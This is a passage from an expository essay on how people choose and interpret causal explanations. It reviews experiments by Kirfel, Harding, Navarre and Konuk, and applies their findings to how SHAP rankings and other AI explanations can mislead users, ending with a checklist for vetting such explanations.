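*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) uses this example to introduce two experiments. Some participants watched two billiard balls get past barriers and push a third ball through a gate. One barrier stopped most balls and the other let most through. The other participants watched two colleagues walk into an office and set off a motion detector, though one colleague had orders to stay away. In some versions, both events were needed for the outcome, while in others either was enough.

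Participants first chose which of two events explained the outcome. They then learned that a man called Ben had seen a similar scene and named one of the two events as the cause. In the first experiment, they knew whether the outcome needed both events and had to infer whether Ben's event was the unusual one. In the second, they knew which event was unusual and had to infer whether both were needed. They answered with a slider, and the table shows their answers converted to a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely").

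| Participants knew | Ben named | They judged whether | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events were needed | one of the events | it was unusual | 85 |
| Either event was enough | one of the events | it was unusual | 41 |
| Which event was unusual | the unusual one | both were needed | 74 |
| Which event was unusual | the usual one | both were needed | 27 |

After checks that people had understood the scenes, 154 of 210 recruits remained in the first experiment and 143 of 213 in the second. Rarity and broken rules had much the same effect on what people inferred.

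People seem to have asked themselves what they would have said in Ben's place. In the first experiment, 89% had chosen the unusual event themselves when both were needed, and 32% when either was enough, which is close to the averages of 85 and 41. In the second experiment, the figures were 87% and 33%. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that both events were needed, once Ben has named the unusual one:

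0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725.

This is close to the average answer of 74. When Ben names the usual event, the correct figure is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. The average answer was 27, so people drew a weaker conclusion than their own choices would justify. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 for this case, which would match the average just as well, but 0.275 is the probability that either event was enough after he names the *unusual* one.

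How people chose causes themselves also affected how much they inferred. In the second experiment, 80 people had followed the common pattern of choosing the unusual event when both events were needed and the usual one when either was enough. Their average answer differed by 59 points depending on which event Ben named. The difference was about 31 points for the 44 people who always chose the unusual event and the 16 who always chose the usual one.

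The experiments show that people can make these inferences, but not how often they do so unprompted. Every participant had just practised choosing an explanation for the same kind of scene, and had only two possibilities to decide between. A speaker may also name a cause for other reasons, such as thinking the listener has not heard about it, so the listener might take it to be news rather than something unusual.

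### Why a speaker would choose that cause

The need to communicate doesn't explain why people prefer the causes they do. If everybody instead preferred usual causes when both causes were needed and unusual ones when either was enough, listeners could make equally good inferences by reversing the rule. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) proposes that speakers name the cause that will help the listener most.

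The model has three parts. A literal listener takes "because of A" to mean only that A was an actual cause, and rules out the possibilities in which it wasn't. A speaker who knows the truth predicts what this listener would do after hearing each explanation, and chooses the most useful one. A pragmatic listener infers from the speaker's choice what she must have known.

The speaker often doesn't know how the listener will use the information. In these cases, the listener in the model plays a *manipulation game*, in which he picks one factor to change and scores a point if the change would alter the outcome. His expected score is the probability that it would.

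In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. He knows about the roof and the drought but not whether the fire depended on the roof alone, the drought alone, both, or either one, and he considers these four possibilities equally likely. Suppose a roof is thatched with probability 0.2 and a drought occurs with probability 0.8. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only in a drought, so the roof scores 0.8. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, so the roof scores 0.2.

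| Bob changes | Roof alone | Drought alone | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the roof | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| the drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If Alice says "because the roof was thatched", a literal Bob rules out "drought alone". Over the other three possibilities, changing the roof scores an average of (1 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67 and changing the drought scores 0.33, so he picks the roof. If she names the drought, he picks the drought. If Alice knows that the fire needed both, she names the roof, the rarer factor, because that will earn Bob 0.8 rather than 0.2. If she knows that either was enough, the scores are reversed and she names the drought. A pragmatic Bob who hears "because the roof was thatched" can therefore rule out "either enough".

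The model reproduces the direction of people's choices and inferences, but only if Bob has considered the possibility that only one factor mattered. In the second billiard-ball experiment, participants knew that either both events were needed or each was enough on its own. With only those two possibilities, a literal listener expects 0.5 from changing either factor, whichever one the speaker names. So the speaker has no reason to prefer one cause, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing. The model can explain the experiment only if people imagine Ben talking to somebody who knew less than they did.

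The model also makes the two preferences equally strong, since Alice gains 0.6 by choosing the better cause in both cases. People chose the unusual event 87% of the time when both events were needed, but the usual event only 67% of the time when either event was enough. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers also like to mention unusual events because listeners are less likely to know about them. This would strengthen the preference for the unusual event and weaken the preference for the usual one.

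In the three-box game, the manipulation game gives the middle box the highest score after both wins, because its scores don't depend on what the player drew. Harding and colleagues write that sampling the alternatives by Lucas and Kemp's rule would turn these scores into those of the counterfactual effect size model. But the scores would still lack that model's adjustment for how much each draw varies. Without that adjustment and with s = 0.73, the scores for the three-ball win are 0.14 for the low draw, 0.26 for the middle and 0.32 for the high, so the high draw scores highest even though people rated it lowest.

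The model also explains how people can learn from what a speaker leaves out. For example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and Charlie is cross. Bob already knows that his lateness is part of the reason. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name only one cause. She says, "Because you were late." She would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob can conclude that he need not apologise for it.

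### A true cause can teach the wrong rule

In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) tested what people learn from named causes when there are many possible rules. Their 298 participants drew a ball from each of four urns, A to D, where the chances of drawing a coloured ball were 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. A player won with a coloured ball from C, or with coloured balls from both A and D, but participants had to discover this rule. They saw ten rounds, which included only four combinations of balls, and then predicted the result of all 16.

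One group saw only the draws and results. For each round, a second group also read the cause that scored highest under both the effect size and necessity-sufficiency models. A third group read a different true cause of the same result.

| Group | People | Average correct, out of 16 | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated cause | 97 | 12.76 | 11.65 |
| No explanation | 103 | 11.93 | 10.00 |
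| Another true cause | 98 | 11.01 | 10.36 |

The highest-rated causes improved participants' predictions, but by less than one correct prediction in 16. These causes always included the draw from urn C, and many participants settled on the rule that a coloured ball from C wins and nothing else matters. This rule gets 14 of the 16 combinations right, so people can predict well without finding the true rule.

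The third group did worse than people who had no explanation, even though every explanation they read was true. The last column shows the expected scores of a Bayesian model that infers which rule would have led a speaker to name each cause. Its expected score is slightly higher with the other true causes than with no explanation.

In *Causal explanations and continuous computation*, Konuk (2025) argues that people don't reason about the speaker in such cases. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, too many for anyone to work out what a speaker would have said under each. If learners had to do this, an explanation would make learning harder, but it seems to make it easier. Konuk proposes that a learner who hears "because of A" pays more attention to A. In his neural-network model, naming an input increases its activation during learning, which pushes the network towards rules where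 that input matters more. He reports that this model fits people's answers better than the Bayesian account. The model also explains how naming a true cause can hinder learning, by drawing attention away from the input that matters most.

Both accounts may be right in different settings. People can work out what Ben would have said when there are two possible structures, but they may rely on attention when there are thousands. The urn experiment does not test whether people would treat a program's output the way they treat a person's explanation, since it presented the causes as part of a game.

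### What a feature ranking may suggest

When a bank tells an applicant "your income counted most", it names a cause, whether or not its software chose that feature the way a person would. Suppose the bank's score adds 5 points for every 1,000 of income and 1 point for every 1,000 of savings. The applicant's income is 2,000 below average and her savings are 8,000 below. In an additive model like this, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, so income gets −10 and savings get −8.

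Now suppose that incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 and savings have a standard deviation of 4,000. Her income is almost average, while her savings are two standard deviations below average. Income comes first because the bank gives it a large weight. If she missed the threshold by 7 points, raising either feature to the average would have got her the loan, so both shortfalls were necessary for the refusal. In the billiard-ball experiment, people who knew that both events were necessary were fairly sure that the named event was unusual. An applicant who reasons in the same way will wrongly conclude that her income is unusually low.

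She may also conclude that her savings were fine, as Bob concluded about the birthday. If she uses the ranking to decide where to look, as Konuk's account suggests, she may overlook her savings when she prepares her next application. The bank could prevent all three mistakes by adding that her income is close to average, that her savings are low, and that improving either would have been enough.

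### What people do with an AI's explanations

None of those experiments involved explaining a program. User studies of AI explanations are common, but they usually measure something else, such as whether people like an explanation or can predict the program's next decision.

Warren and colleagues (2022) gave 127 volunteers explanations from a simple system that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. A causal explanation might say that a driver was under the limit *because* she drank on a full stomach, and a counterfactual one that she would have been over it *if* her stomach had been empty. People felt more satisfaction and trust when given counterfactual explanations, but they predicted the system's decisions no better than with causal ones. They also found explanations easier to understand when these cited categorical features, such as a full or empty stomach, rather than continuous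 ones, such as the amount of alcohol. One possible reason is that a full stomach has only one alternative, while an amount of alcohol has many. The study did not test what people concluded about drinking and driving outside the system.

Later experiments used a similar app and added a version about unfamiliar chemicals, with the same numbers under different labels. In the first of these experiments, 177 people rated explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted 16 new ones. They again found counterfactual explanations more helpful but predicted no better with them. Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

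In the second, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's somewhat more often after counterfactual explanations. This advantage came from cases the app classified as safe, while causal explanations worked better for those it classified as unsafe. In both kinds of case, the better explanation explicitly mentioned the dangerous outcome, which may have made it more memorable.

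Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed all of the app's decisions, making them wrong. Familiarity then made people less likely to agree with the app, presumably because they could see that its decisions about drinkers made no sense. "Accuracy" in these studies means agreement with the app, so it measures understanding only when the app is right. The counterfactual and causal explanations also cited the same features, so the results can't show which feature an explanation should name.

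In two experiments with 364 people in total, Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn tested whether explanations of an AI's predictions changed what people believed about causes in the real world. Counterfactual explanations made people more likely to think that the features the AI used were real causes, though the explanations gave them no good reason to believe this. In the second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, reduced this effect. The experiment measured stated beliefs right after the warning, so it doesn't show that people will remember the warning when they act.

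Experts can also be misled. In a field experiment at a public employment service, counsellors shown SHAP values made worse decisions when a displayed feature conflicted with their own beliefs. They may have taken the values as claims about what keeps people out of work, and rejected sound predictions because those claims seemed wrong. Or the conflict may have made them trust the system less. The worse decisions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether counsellors would react the same way to a counterfactual explanation.

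None of these studies varied how unusual the cited feature was. Direct tests of normality in AI explanations seem to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026, though psychologists still vary it in settings without AI. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) had 215 people explain outcomes when some events were hidden and some were rarer than others. A test with AI could show two groups the same model, decision and top-ranked feature, tell one group that the feature's value is common and the other that it is rare, and then ask both whether changing that feature alone would have changed the decision. If people treat a ranking as they treated Ben's answer, the group told that the value is rare should say yes more often.

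### Checking an explanation

Someone who has to approve an explanation before others rely on it can ask four questions. The example here is SHAP's explanation of the three-ball win, in which the low draw ranked first by a small margin.

1. What did the method hold fixed? SHAP often redraws the other balls too, so the low draw's score does not show what would have happened if only that ball had changed.
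2. Which alternatives did it draw? These came from the actual boxes, and another background could have produced a tie.
3. What did it treat as normal? Here it was whatever the boxes usually give, but for a loan somebody has to choose the norm.
4. What will a reader infer? The simplest way to find out is to show the explanation to a few people like those who will use it, and ask them questions whose answers the model can supply.

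| Question for readers | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Would the player have lost if only the low ball had been black? | No, the other two were enough |
| Was a coloured ball from the low box unusual? | Yes, its probability was 0.05 |
| Did the high ball contribute, despite its score of 0.020? | Yes, it belongs to two of the three pairs that were causes |
| Which ball is most likely to decide another round? | The middle one, with a probability of 0.905 against 0.5 for each of the others |

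Readers seem most likely to get the first question wrong. They know that the low ball is rare, and in the billiard-ball experiment, people who heard a rare event named as the cause tended to conclude that the outcome would not have happened without it. A sentence such as "any two coloured balls would have won" should correct this, and asking new readers the same question will show whether it does.
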